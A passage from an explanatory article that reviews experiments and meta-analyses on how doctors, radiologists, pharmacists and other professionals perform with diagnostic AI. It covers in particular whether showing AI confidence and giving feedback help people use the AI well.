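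A rough calculation suggests that the endoscopists did not use the AI perfectly. In 86% of cases, the AI gave an answer that they found clear, and 84.9% of those answers were right. An endoscopist who copied every clear answer and got 52% of the remaining cases right would have matched the group's 80.2% accuracy. Even the endoscopists' least confident diagnoses without the AI were right 64% of the time, so following this rule would probably have been more accurate than weighing the AI's answers against their own judgment.

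Reverberi and colleagues report that endoscopists using the AI outperformed both unaided endoscopists and the AI alone. The advantage over the AI depends on counting its unclear outputs as errors, which puts its accuracy at 72.9%, or 79.3% if software rather than endoscopists interprets its labels. When those cases are excluded, the AI alone was more accurate than endoscopists using it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of an esophageal condition, cites several earlier studies in which endoscopists using AI were also less accurate than the AI alone.

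Some of the 3.4-point gain could also come from practice, because the endoscopists always used the AI in the second session. However, they received no feedback, and the researchers kept the sessions apart to limit memory effects. In the radiology experiment, most participants worked with and without the AI in random order.

Still, how the AI's confidence was displayed may have mattered. A label that keeps changing is easy to read as doubt, whereas a radiologist who sees 40% has to compare it with the base rate to know what it implies. The endoscopists also had to report the AI's diagnosis and rate its confidence every time, which may have made them attend to it. An experiment could test these explanations by showing the same doctors the same AI's confidence as a number, as a changing label, or with a request to rate it.

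### What the reviews add

Two experiments can't show which result is more typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These are the experiments in the 74 studies mentioned earlier. The review measures differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
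|---|---|---|
| People with AI vs. people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI vs. the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when people are better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI is better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI thus helped people on average, although there were signs of publication bias in favor of this result. People improved on the AI's performance mainly when they were better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments in the review, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

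Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The medical experiments fit this pattern, since the AI outperformed most of the radiologists and, when its output was clear, the endoscopists, and neither group made full use of it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using a version of GPT-4 also scored slightly below the AI alone.

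Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to displaying the AI's confidence, because it made no significant difference. However, their review recorded only whether people saw a confidence level, not whether it was calibrated or informative. If good displays help and misleading ones hurt, their average effect could easily be close to zero.

A later reanalysis of the same 74 studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) by Berger, Burton and colleagues, suggests that feedback may also matter. Only ten of the studies told participants the right answers as they went along. A typical study had about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. People with AI scored 0.12 higher than the better of the person or the AI alone in experiments with feedback, and 0.17 lower in those without it, but the evidence for a difference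 between the two kinds of experiment was weak.

The link with feedback was stronger in experiments that also explained the AI's answers, where the figures were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies had assigned feedback at random, so other features of the experiments could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that had data on every case. In these, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it. An AI's confidence could be such a signal. That would fit the experiments by Li and Steyvers, in which people learned from feedback what an AI's confidence meant.

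### Recent studies with professionals

Few recent studies have tested displays of uncertainty on professionals, and they measured quite different outcomes. In two randomized trials from 2025, pharmacists checked whether a container held the prescribed medicine. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly pharmacists responded and what they decided.

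In the other trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, each pharmacist checked 100 medicines without an AI and 100 with one while a device tracked their eyes. Some saw only whether the AI classified the pill's imprint, color, shape and groove as matching the prescription. Others also saw a chart of the AI's probabilities. Both groups checked the same medicines, so the design can separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of having an AI. It does not separate the effects of calibrated and miscalibrated uncertainty.

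In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers concluded that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent overreliance. But they had deliberately included errors with low uncertainty as well as high, and a sensible user of the score would often accept a wrong answer with low uncertainty. The study also had no comparison group working without the score.

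*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that accuracy fell when participants saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. It rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. Since the diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, either could have caused the improvement.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) measured clinicians' accuracy and confidence. Clinicians diagnosed autism correctly in 62.5% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. The system did not yet show a confidence level for its suggestions. Its developers plan to add this and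 to make calibration a central goal.

The largest study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of cases when it reported a clot and in 97% when it did not. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed and patient mortality stayed about the same.

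Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking it as carefully. Mortality remained stable, which makes a large harm less likely, but false diagnoses could still have risen modestly. To tell learning from overreliance, researchers would need independent readings of the scans on which radiologists changed their habits, and a record of the AI's confidence on each one.
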